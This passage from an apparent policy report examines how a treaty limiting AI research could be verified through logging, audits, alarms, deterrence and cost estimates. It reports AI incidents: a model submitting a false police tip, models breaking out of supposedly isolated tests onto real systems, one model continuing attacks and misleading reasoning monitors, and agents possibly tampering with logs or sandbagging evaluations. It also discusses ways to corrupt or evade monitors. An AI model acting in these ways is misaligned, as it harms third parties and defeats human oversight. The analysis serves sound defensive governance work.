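The equivalent of conversion time is the time a prover would need to turn forbidden research into an advantage its rival could not easily reverse. Nobody has measured it, but a rough calculation shows how much it depends on the pace of research.

As assumed earlier, better software triples what developers can get from a given amount of compute each year. Suppose the parties can tolerate a secret gain of 10%.

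| Pace of software progress | Gain in 51 days | Time to gain 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling every year | 17% | 32 days |
| Three times as fast | 58% | 11 days |
| Ten times as fast | 360% | 3 days |

These gains are for a whole research program running at full speed, so a prover with 6,000 hidden GPUs would gain less. At the slowest pace, a one-month goal like the IAEA's would be enough. At the fastest, the verifier would have to finish in three days work that takes 51 days in the example.

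Lifland is among those who expect little time. He wants companies to start pacing as soon as possible, partly because of the software overhang. OpenAI's figures from August 2026 partly support both sides. Its agents already did about three times as many workdays as its people, which suggests that the pace could rise quickly. But people still had to step in often, and as long as they have to direct the work, adding agents may not speed it up in proportion.

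How long a lead lasts matters as much as the pace. A violation discovered on day 51 does little lasting harm if the rival can catch up within a few months, but even a perfect audit that day may come too late if a short lead can become permanent. The parties should review the deadline often, because neither question is settled and a deadline that suits today's agents could be ten times too long for their successors.

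### How long detection has taken at one company

Anthropic took more than two months to detect and report an unintended action by one of its models. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

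Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes this kind of behavior without naming the organizations involved and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police first heard of the tip when Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

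Recording probably caused little of this delay, since Anthropic still had the model's exact words. Most of the 81 days must have gone into noticing the run, investigating it and deciding whom to tell. A violation that ran on 6,000 GPUs for 81 days would use 11.7 million GPU-hours, about three and a half times the allowance.

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was probably not looking for false police tips, whereas a verifier would know which rule it was checking. But Anthropic could read all its own records and had no opponent trying to mislead it, advantages that a verifier in a rival state would lack.

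After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July that it had found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, the company found some that the search had missed, including evidence of a fourth incident from January.

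### Reasons to audit later

The fourth incident also shows the value of keeping old records. After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

Cankaya wants a treaty to use *retroactive screening* of this kind. If a verifier can reread old records with new software, a prover that disguises its research has to fool both today's inspectors and every tool the verifier might have later. Anthropic's experience supports only part of this argument. Its first search had left out the relevant transcripts, so a wider search solved the problem, and a better reading of the transcripts already searched might not have. Either approach works only while the prover still has the readable originals.

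Extra time can also allow auditors to correct a hasty judgment. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they had written in their reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers reran the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on when the evidence that its surroundings were real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blamed the mistake partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. A mistake like this could end an agreement between rival governments.

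Later audits are also safer for the prover's secrets, because a three-month-old record may describe a model that is already on sale, while a live reading shows what a data center is doing today. The complicated software that interprets the records can also stay in the guarded audit room, where it doesn't need to process them as fast as the data center produces them.

False alarms also become more common as tests become more frequent. According to its 2001 glossary, the IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of 5% or less in its statistical tests for missing material. At a 5% rate, a verifier that tested every day would raise about 18 false alarms a year against an honest prover, compared with one or two if it tested every two weeks. It could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more real violations. A false alarm does more damage if the system responds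 by stopping the work. After a false alarm in a delayed audit, the prover has to explain job 4417. If a live system wrongly blocked the job for the whole 30-day dispute, 1,000 GPUs could lose 720,000 GPU-hours.

### Reasons to check live

The main argument for live checks is that the gain from a violation may be irreversible. Inspectors who find a missing fuel assembly can put it back under seal, but if they find that secret experiments produced a better training method, the prover's researchers will still know the method even after the model is deleted. The parties could correct the total by subtracting 7.3 million GPU-hours from the prover's future allowances, which would stop its permitted research for about a month, but the prover would keep its head start.

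A live check can also prevent an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Separate monitors read stored transcripts for problems the classifier may have missed.

Anthropic tested live monitors and monitors that read stored reasoning against its earlier incidents. The live monitors reliably caught the behavior. The others missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claim that everything was simulated persuaded them too. This supports monitoring actions as well as explanations more than it supports monitoring in real time, since a monitor could also check for internet access a month later. The test was also easier than detecting a new kind of violation, because Anthropic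 already knew what had happened.

Where monitoring is too slow or unreliable, the remaining option is to remove the ability to do harm. After the police tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Under a treaty, a hard cap on the bandwidth between groups of chips would similarly restrict large secret training runs.

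### Live alarms for sudden violations, audits for slow ones

The IAEA distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes enough material for a weapon in a short time, from *protracted diversion*, in which it takes a little at a time. Live checks and later audits could be divided the same way, with a few simple alarms to catch sudden, large violations and audits to look for slow ones.

| Live measure | Condition for an alarm | Left for later audits |
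|---|---|---|
| Seals on equipment | Someone opens one | Cheating that needs no physical access |
| Checkpoints | The hourly checkpoint is late | False entries in a punctual checkpoint |
| Traffic between groups of chips | It exceeds the cap | Experiments inside one group |
| Text leaving the site | It falls far below the declared level | Filler text and small shortfalls |

Suppose 80,000 of the example facility's GPUs normally serve customers, and an alarm sounds if outgoing text stays below 60% of its usual volume for an hour. If the prover moved 50,000 of those GPUs to capabilities research, the volume would fall to about 38%, and the alarm would sound after 50,000 GPU-hours of forbidden work. Without the alarm, the same violation could run for 51 days and use 61 million GPU-hours, or 18 allowances. If the prover moved only 6,000 GPUs, the volume would fall to about 93%, which could easily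 be an ordinary dip in demand. The verifier would have to find that violation by re-running samples and checking whether the logged jobs needed all the hours recorded for them.

The prover could use filler text to evade the traffic alarm for a while, but doing so would create evidence that it could not take back.

These alarms need not reveal much. Cankaya proposes that the sensors guarding against hidden radio and sound signals send the verifier only an alarm. A traffic meter could do the same if it compared the volume with the agreed minimum inside its sealed case. A cut cable would also produce silence, so the meter should send a short "no alarm" message on a fixed schedule, and the verifier should treat a missing message as an alarm.

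The parties would also have to agree on what an alarm triggers. Anthropic can let a classifier end a task automatically because a mistake harms only Anthropic. If alarms triggered automatic shutdowns under an agreement between states, a verifier could switch off a rival's data center by tampering with its own meter. A safer rule would give inspectors the right to enter within a day and require the verifier to audit the hours around the alarm first, so those hours would be selected with almost no wait.

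## Ways around the whole system, and deterrence

A prover that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest point in the whole system instead of trying to beat every alarm and audit. Lifland describes two basic ways to get around almost any limit on AI research. A company can mislead auditors about the compute they can see, or do the forbidden work on hidden compute. A state can also corrupt the monitoring or openly stop cooperating.

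| Route | Main countermeasures | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Unlogged work at hidden or exempt sites, or on another firm's chips or models | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers, limits on outside data | Good against large training runs, weak against small experiments |
| Logged work under a false label | Broad definitions, random checks, tests of the resulting models | Good for large projects, weak for cheap ideas |
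| Corrupted equipment or staff | Duplicate monitors, guards, inspections | Probably good against a company, untested against a state |
| Refusal or withdrawal | Treating refusal as a violation, threats of retaliation | Easy to notice, hard to stop |

Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on their scheme for companies. Their diagram puts five of them, attacks 1 to 4 and 6, between the chips and the database, where they either keep work out of the log (unlogged work) or corrupt what the logger writes (corrupted monitoring). The other two come between the database and the published totals. Attack 5 uses external compute, which is a kind of unlogged work, and attack 7 misclassifies capabilities research, which is a false label.

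Dean and Larsen worry most about attacks 5 and 7, which a company can carry out without anyone intending to deceive. A team that is short of GPU-hours might buy training data from a contractor that generates it with its own models. Another team might describe only the safety part of a mixed project. Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure explicitly state that the company did neither, so that using either loophole would require someone to make a false statement.

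### Work that no log reaches

Nobody knows how much computing a state could hide. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that intelligence agencies' past counts of covert assets, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15%. It says chips would probably be easier to count than missiles, but that it would probably still be hard to tell whether China had moved 5% of its compute to secret data centers. If a state hid 5% of its compute and used it all for capabilities research, while also using its full 10% allowance at declared sites, it would do about 45% more of this research than the rule permits.

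Hidden chips could also work with monitored ones. In reinforcement learning, a secret site could compute a model's updates while declared sites generated the far more numerous attempts at tasks. The prover would have to get those attempts out past the taps and send updated models back in, so accurate re-runs and memory checks at known sites also make hidden sites less useful. The author later added that such checks are probably workable.

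Small sites are another gap. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) requires states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 GPUs. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that a state could still train a model on many small clusters linked over the internet. MIRI has since added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale training run and forces the evader to use five times as many clusters. The draft also has states locate most existing chips at the start, protects whistleblowers and allows inspections of suspicious sites. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a network of tens of thousands of clusters, each visited by technicians, could stay secret.

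That conclusion is less reassuring for a limit on research, because separate experiments can run on unconnected clusters. A cluster of 16 H100s provides 5,376 GPU-hours in two weeks, so 625 such clusters would match the example facility's whole allowance. Each could run only small experiments (job 4417 would take 250 days on one), but small experiments make up much of research. Tracking the chips is the better defense, because it works regardless of what they are running.

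A developer could also rent computing power and split its work among several accounts. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study developers who divide or modify workloads to avoid regulation, and conclude that cloud providers could probably detect this. Detection helps only if the provider is willing to report what it finds, and a provider allied with the prover would not be.

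To deal with companies that get outside help, the AI Futures Project suggests a ban on buying AI-generated data and on training with customers' data. Embedded auditors could check purchases against contracts and invoices, but they would find it much harder to detect a research idea from another company's model that arrived in an employee's notes.

### False labels and unexpected progress

Westover and Sheffield set a useful standard for any definition of capabilities research: limiting the work it covers should still slow AI progress when companies reframe their projects to fall outside the definition. Broad definitions and random checks of projects help meet that standard, but they can miss an idea that needs few resources and has a large effect.

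Auditors can also test the models that the research produces. The AI Futures Project wants governments to measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the limits accordingly. If a model improves much faster than the declared research could explain, the auditor has reason to look for mislabeled or hidden work, even without knowing where it took place. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on research tasks and having AI systems review the company's research for signs that it trained the models to underperform.

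This check is crude because an honest company can have an unusually good idea. It also depends on the prover handing over its best model, which a state with a secret project would not do.

### Corrupting the monitors

A dishonest prover would gain little by switching off a monitor, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. Cankaya points out that the prover would instead have to take control of the monitor and make it produce false records plausible enough to survive later audits. If monitors from different suppliers check one another, the prover has to corrupt all of them at once.

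It may be easier to tamper with equipment before or during installation, or to exploit the chip flaws discussed earlier. Cankaya expects guards and random inspections to be the main defense, but has not yet worked out how to protect each stage of the equipment's life. Inspectors would also have to guard the recording of normal work that a power monitor like Kimpson's learns from.

People can also be corrupted. Cankaya suggests inspection teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another, so that bribing or threatening one member is not enough to compromise an inspection. A company might also bribe officials to ignore a breach. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be easier to expose under a limit on compute than under a limit based on expert judgments of risk, because an official can defend a bad judgment as an honest opinion.

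An agent could also alter the record without its owner's knowledge, perhaps to hide a mistake or run a job that nobody approved. The AI Futures Project says companies may need plans for catching models that try to gain unmonitored access to their data centers. A job launched this way would look to a verifier much like a secret project run by the owner.

The defense is to keep the logger and its signing key out of the agent's reach, which both the prover and the verifier want. Any penalty would fall on the prover, so it deters the agent only indirectly, by giving the prover, as the agent's owner, a reason to guard the log.

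### Refusing access or leaving

If a prover turns inspectors away, they may never get direct evidence of forbidden research. Baker and colleagues note that the parties can presume that a refusal hides a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. Either rule would keep a prover from benefiting from the lack of evidence, but the inspectors would still not have access to the building.

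The strongest proposed response, from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, is a threat to destroy a defector's chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that this threat would work reliably. If detection took several days, AI systems might already have improved themselves too far for anyone to catch up, or the defector might have copied its models and research out of the data centers before the strike, which would give it a head start in rebuilding.

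Forethought also worries that a defector could set millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. It proposes guardrails on AI systems worldwide to block such searches. But the defector runs its own models, so the other side would also have to verify their guardrails. The threat of destruction makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

### Whistleblowers as a backstop

People can report hidden sites, false labels and tampering. Baker and colleagues list six ways to verify an agreement, including whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three have precedents and need little new technology. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

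Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others. With 300 people in on the secret, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

With 20 people, it falls to 18%. A government can also choose people it trusts and punish those who talk, so the true figure could be lower.

If research agents do most of the work of a secret project, fewer people have to know about it. Whistleblowers are therefore a better backstop against a large construction project than against a small team that directs many agents at an existing site.

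Interviews have a similar weakness, because accomplices may be able to lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues think better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. A state can gather intelligence without the prover's consent, though it may struggle to convince third parties without exposing its sources.

### When cheating is worth the risk

No countermeasure has to be perfect if the prover is a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described this kind of opponent in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. As Cankaya applies their model to treaties, the verifier deters cheating when

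chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

Suppose the prover is considering a year of hidden research on 6,000 GPUs. It values the results at $2 billion and expects that discovery would cost it $20 billion in sanctions and lost trade. If each two-week audit has only a 1% chance of exposing the work, the chance over 26 audits is

1 − 0.99^26 ≈ 23%.

The expected cost is then $4.6 billion, more than twice the gain, so a rational prover would not cheat. Even weak checks can deter a prover that has to get past them repeatedly.

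The calculation assumes that each audit carries an independent risk of detection. Cankaya acknowledges that an attacker could build a copy of the monitoring system and practice in secret until it found a method that worked. If practice cut the risk to 0.1% per audit, the chance of detection over the year would be 2.6% and the expected cost about $0.5 billion, low enough to make cheating profitable. Changing the checks frequently would make practice less useful, as would keeping some of them secret.

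**The penalties may be too small to deter cheating.** Dean and Larsen would start by putting disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of AI developers. That law's penalties go up to $1 million, which would rent only 330,000 to 670,000 GPU-hours at the prices given earlier. Dean and Larsen therefore want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with serious liability, such as financial reporting. They expect this would push chief executives and boards to check their own companies, which matters because employees could cheat without the leadership's knowledge.

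When the parties are states, the verifier may hesitate to punish a violation because it wants to save the agreement. If the prover expected only one in four detections to lead to punishment, the expected cost in the example would fall from $4.6 billion to $1.15 billion, which is less than the gain from the violation.

**The gain may have no practical limit.** Suppose the prover sees a 5% chance that its secret research will produce a permanent lead worth $1 trillion. The expected gain is then $50 billion, so a $20 billion penalty would not deter the prover even if detection were certain.

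The parties can deter violations by raising the penalty, as Plan A does, or by detecting them early enough to keep the gain small. Cankaya aims for a system in which any evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, but leaves open how much secret research would be enough to matter, so the deterrence argument is incomplete.

### Fault or fraud?

Deterrence also depends on distinguishing cheating from malfunction. When a hash fails to match, the cause could be cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a mistake in the auditing software. Cankaya calls this the *attribution problem* and cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programs as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

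A verifier can decide how to respond to failed checks by counting them. Suppose tests before the agreement show that honest re-runs fail once in 10,000 attempts. A verifier that makes 3,200 checks would then see at least one failure in 27% of audits of an honest prover, but five or more in only about one audit in 47,000. It should therefore run the job again after a single failure and investigate if it sees five.

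A prover could try to hide its cheating within the normal failure rate, but at 0.01% of the example facility's capacity, this would hide only 3,360 GPU-hours every two weeks. Blaming the power meter would work better, since its margin of error could cover thousands of GPUs. Accidental faults also tend to cluster. A bad software update could make hundreds of re-runs fail at once, so even a large number of failures doesn't prove bad intent.

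Cankaya has not settled the steps of the escalating investigation that would follow. If a re-run of job 4417 failed, they might be these:

1. The audit room repeats the re-run on different machines.
2. The prover opens related records, including the maintenance history of the GPUs that ran the job.
3. Inspectors examine those GPUs and interview the staff responsible.
4. If the prover refuses a step or has no adequate explanation by a deadline, the parties record a procedural violation.

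The last step lets the verifier respond without proving intent, which may be impossible. The verifier could, for example, deduct ten times the disputed GPU-hours from the prover's future allowance. An honest prover would lose little from an occasional small fault, while one that kept blaming faults for large discrepancies would soon use up its research allowance. The same rule should apply when a prover blames its own agent. Otherwise, blaming the agent would become the easiest excuse, and the verifier would have little chance of disproving it.

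## What logging costs

Even a prover that always follows the rule has to pay for equipment and staff, and it loses some speed. Cankaya expects states and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These limits are judgments about politics and business, and Cankaya's earlier paper on network taps set the upper limit at 5%.

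Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, with 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion. At the same price per GPU, the example facility would cost $4.65 billion, so the two limits come to $465 million and $46.5 million.

### A year of records

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much storage the example facility's records would need:

1. At 200 million tokens a second, the facility produces 6.3 quadrillion tokens a year.
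2. If the server sends each token in its own packet and the tap hashes every packet, that makes 6.3 quadrillion hashes. At 32 bytes each, they fill about 200 petabytes (a petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 terabytes).
3. Each token travels in a wrapper of labels and timestamps about 200 bytes long, so the readable records fill 1,260 PB.
4. In early 2026 a 28-terabyte hard drive cost about €500. The readable records need 45,000 drives, which cost €22.5 million.

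Cankaya and colleagues estimate that logging would cost less than 1% of the cost of the data center. Storing the hashes would take another 7,200 drives, which would cost €3.6 million.

They call the estimate a pessimistic upper bound because almost all of the 1,260 PB is the wrapping around the tokens. At four bytes each, which is more than enough for a vocabulary of 200,000, the tokens alone would fill about 25 PB, or 900 drives. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would shrink the hashes to 2 PB. But a prover that stored only the tokens would have to rebuild the discarded wrapping exactly to pass an audit.

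The 25 PB also excludes inputs from users and agents. With nine input tokens for every output token, as in Cankaya's average request, inputs would add 227 PB. Agents mostly resend the same conversation, so storing repeated text once could remove much of that volume.

Cankaya and colleagues include only the price of the drives in their estimate. Storing a second copy of the logs would double that cost. If each drive draws 10 watts, 45,000 of them use 450 kilowatts, about 0.3% of the site's power. If drives last five years, the prover must replace a fifth of them every year.

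Agents' files could take up more space. If job 4417 trains a two-terabyte model and saves it every hour for four days, the saved versions will fill 192 terabytes. Enough of these jobs to use the whole research allowance for a year would fill 175 PB. Traffic between chips is far too large to keep. At full load, one unit of 256 GPUs could exchange 25.6 terabytes a second with other units, which would fill the 1,260 PB archive in 14 hours.

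### Drive prices in late 2026

Hard drives have become much more expensive since that estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reported in August 2026 that a 30-terabyte hard drive cost $1,216, up from $495 a year earlier, according to an index from a storage vendor. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, found a 20-terabyte drive on sale for $549.99 in November, compared with $249.99 two years earlier. Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, blames demand from AI data centers and disrupted supplies of helium, which fills high-capacity drives.

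Large buyers with long contracts seem to pay much less. Seagate shipped 220 exabytes (220 million TB) in the quarter to October 2, 90% of it to data centers, according to an account of its earnings call (鲍, *希捷电话会*, 2026). ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка Seagate в ЦОД-сегменте подскочила на 63 %* (2026) gives Seagate's data-center revenue as $3.4 billion, which works out to about $17 a terabyte.

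| Price used | Per terabyte | Drives for 1,260 PB | Share of the facility's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate's data-center average | $17 | $22 million | 0.5% |
| Retail drive, November | $27.50 | $35 million | 0.7% |
| Vendor's index, August | $41 | $51 million | 1.1% |

At the highest price, the wasteful version of the archive exceeds the 1% target by itself. The drives may be harder to get than to pay for, because Seagate has committed most of its high-capacity output through 2028. Cankaya used a figure of 15 million H100-equivalents for the world's stock of AI chips in April 2026, which is 150 times the example facility. Full archives for all of them, including hashes, would need about 219 exabytes, roughly what Seagate ships in three months. Storing bare outputs and grouped hashes would need about 4 exabytes.

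### Taps, hashing and delay

Taps on the outward links are very cheap. Cankaya estimates the traffic of a 200,000-GPU site, multiplies it by 100 to be safe, and finds that the taps would require about 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture) at $5,000 each. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of Colossus 1. Cankaya and colleagues extrapolate from published designs that one $4,000 FPGA could hash about 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits. This rate exceeds their high estimate of the example facility's outgoing traffic.

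Monitoring internal links costs more. Cankaya estimates 0.3% to 0.75% of the facility's cost for taps on the links to storage and 0.2% to 1.5% for sampling the links between chips. The higher figures include the cost of replacing optical parts that don't work with splitters. All these estimates cover materials only.

Supply could again be the bigger obstacle. Sampling the links between chips takes one optical switch for each unit of 256 GPUs, or about 58,600 switches for the world's stock. Manufacturers made about 10,000 such switches in 2023 and by one forecast will make just over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with outward links, adding storage links over months or a year, and leaving the links between chips for last.

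The gateway delays each message by 10 to 100 milliseconds, about as long as a model takes to generate one token, to mask any signals in the timing. If session 4409 made 500 model calls and the gateway delayed messages in both directions, the session would take 10 to 100 seconds longer. On internal links, a glass splitter adds no delay, but it diverts 5% or 10% of the light. Cankaya expects the 10% version to cause measurably more link failures, and even a brief failure can interrupt a large training run.

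A broken outward tap would cut off the chips behind it. At Cankaya's assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the example facility would earn about $35 million a day at full load. Nine hours of tap failures a year would cost $13 million in lost revenue, many times the price of the taps.

### Lost speed and repeated work

Measured slowdowns from reproducible software vary widely. In *LLM-42*, a reproducible program for multiplying matrices was 63% slower than the standard one. The 34% overhead given earlier comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and applies to complete inference software. *BlockLock* found that kernels whose output doesn't depend on batch size more than doubled response times, while fixing the shape of the batch added only 5.4% to 6.9%. *BlockLock*'s tests used models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and batches of four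 requests, so the result may not carry over to a large service. DeepSeek, by contrast, reported minimal overhead for a frontier model.

If every job takes 5.4% longer, the prover needs 5.4% more GPUs to do the same work, which would cost about $250 million at the example facility. A 34% slowdown would raise that cost to $1.6 billion. Cankaya's method of recording the batch size and keeping the fast software would avoid nearly all of this cost, but it does not work for every model.

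Re-running samples of text takes very little compute. At DeepSeek's published speeds, 3,200 average requests take less than one GPU-hour. Zero-knowledge proofs take more compute but are still practical. At the rate Cankaya estimates for a 13-billion-parameter model, 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a 200,000-GPU fleet, could prove about 11,000 responses a day.

To check training, an auditor has to start from a saved version of the model and re-run part of the job, using as much computing as that part originally took. If job 4417 saved its weights every hour, the smallest possible check would take 1,000 GPU-hours. A hundred checks every two weeks would use 0.3% of the facility's capacity, and 3,200 would use 9.5%. Saving the weights every minute would reduce the capacity needed for 3,200 checks to 0.16%, but each four-day job would produce 11.5 PB of saved weights. The verifier should therefore make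 far fewer checks on training than on text.

### People, disputes and secrets

Cankaya's design also needs guards, inspectors, technicians and auditors, but Cankaya does not estimate what they would cost.

By a rough guess, staff could cost more than the hardware. Keeping one guard post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so if the example facility has 20 posts, it needs about 100 guards. Suppose it also has 100 inspectors, technicians and auditors, and each of the 200 people costs $250,000 a year. The total is $50 million a year, or 5.4% of the facility's cost over five years.

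Disputes add to the cost. Job 4417 could lose 720,000 GPU-hours to a false alarm, worth $1.1 million to $2.2 million at the rental prices used earlier. Engineers would also work more slowly, since they would have to record every software version and check that each new program gave reproducible results before using it.

The archive also creates a risk of theft. If it added a 1% chance each year of losing research worth $5 billion, the expected loss would be $50 million a year, equal to the entire staff bill. Keeping readable records for six months instead of a year would reduce both this risk and the number of drives. For comparison, until May 2026, the strictest level of the US government's logging rules required civilian agencies to keep full copies of their network traffic for only 72 hours.

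### What stock exchanges already do

The capture equipment already works in financial markets. The German exchange mentioned earlier uses 60 taps, and European trading rules require timestamped evidence that auditors can use. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail serves a similar purpose. Some traders try to deceive the market. In 2013 an American regulator ordered the trader Michael Coscia and his firm to pay $2.8 million for "spoofing", or placing orders with the intent to cancel them.

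One commercial tap records times to within 100 trillionths of a second and holds 60 terabytes. At the high estimate of 40 gigabytes a second, the example facility's outgoing traffic would fill it in 25 minutes, so a data center needs much more storage connected to its taps.

The exchange precedent is less useful for estimating how much distrust adds to the cost. An exchange owns its taps and wants accurate records, and the traders it watches don't control the building. Logging under a treaty also requires duplicate processors, guards and an audit room, which the price of an exchange's equipment doesn't include.

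### Which cost could break the target?

The shares below are for the example facility. The audit room is assumed to have three racks of 32 GPUs each.

| Item | Share of the facility's cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One-year archive, including hashes | 0.5–1.3% | Calculated from current drive prices |
| Taps on outward links | 0.01% | Estimated from parts prices |
| Taps on links to storage | 0.3–0.75% | Estimated from parts prices |
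| Taps on links between chips | 0.2–1.5% | Estimated from parts prices |
| Audit room | 0.1% | Assumed size |
| Staff for five years | 5.4% | Assumed numbers and pay |
| Reproducible inference | Near zero to 34% or more | Measured in tests, mostly on small models |

The equipment comes to between 1% and 4%. A prover could keep this well below 1% by tapping only the outward links and storing only tokens, but the verifier would then have less evidence about training. Staff would raise the total to between 6% and 9%, which is above the 1% target but within the 10% one. Reproducible inference could put the total over 10%, since even BlockLock's 5.4% would raise it to about 12%. The choice of inference software therefore affects the budget more than the price of any monitoring device.

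Guards take up a larger share of the cost at smaller sites, because a guard post costs the same whatever the size of the building. A site with 1,000 GPUs would cost about $46.5 million. One round-the-clock guard post would cost $6.25 million over five years, or 13% of the site's cost, and the verifier would still have to buy taps.
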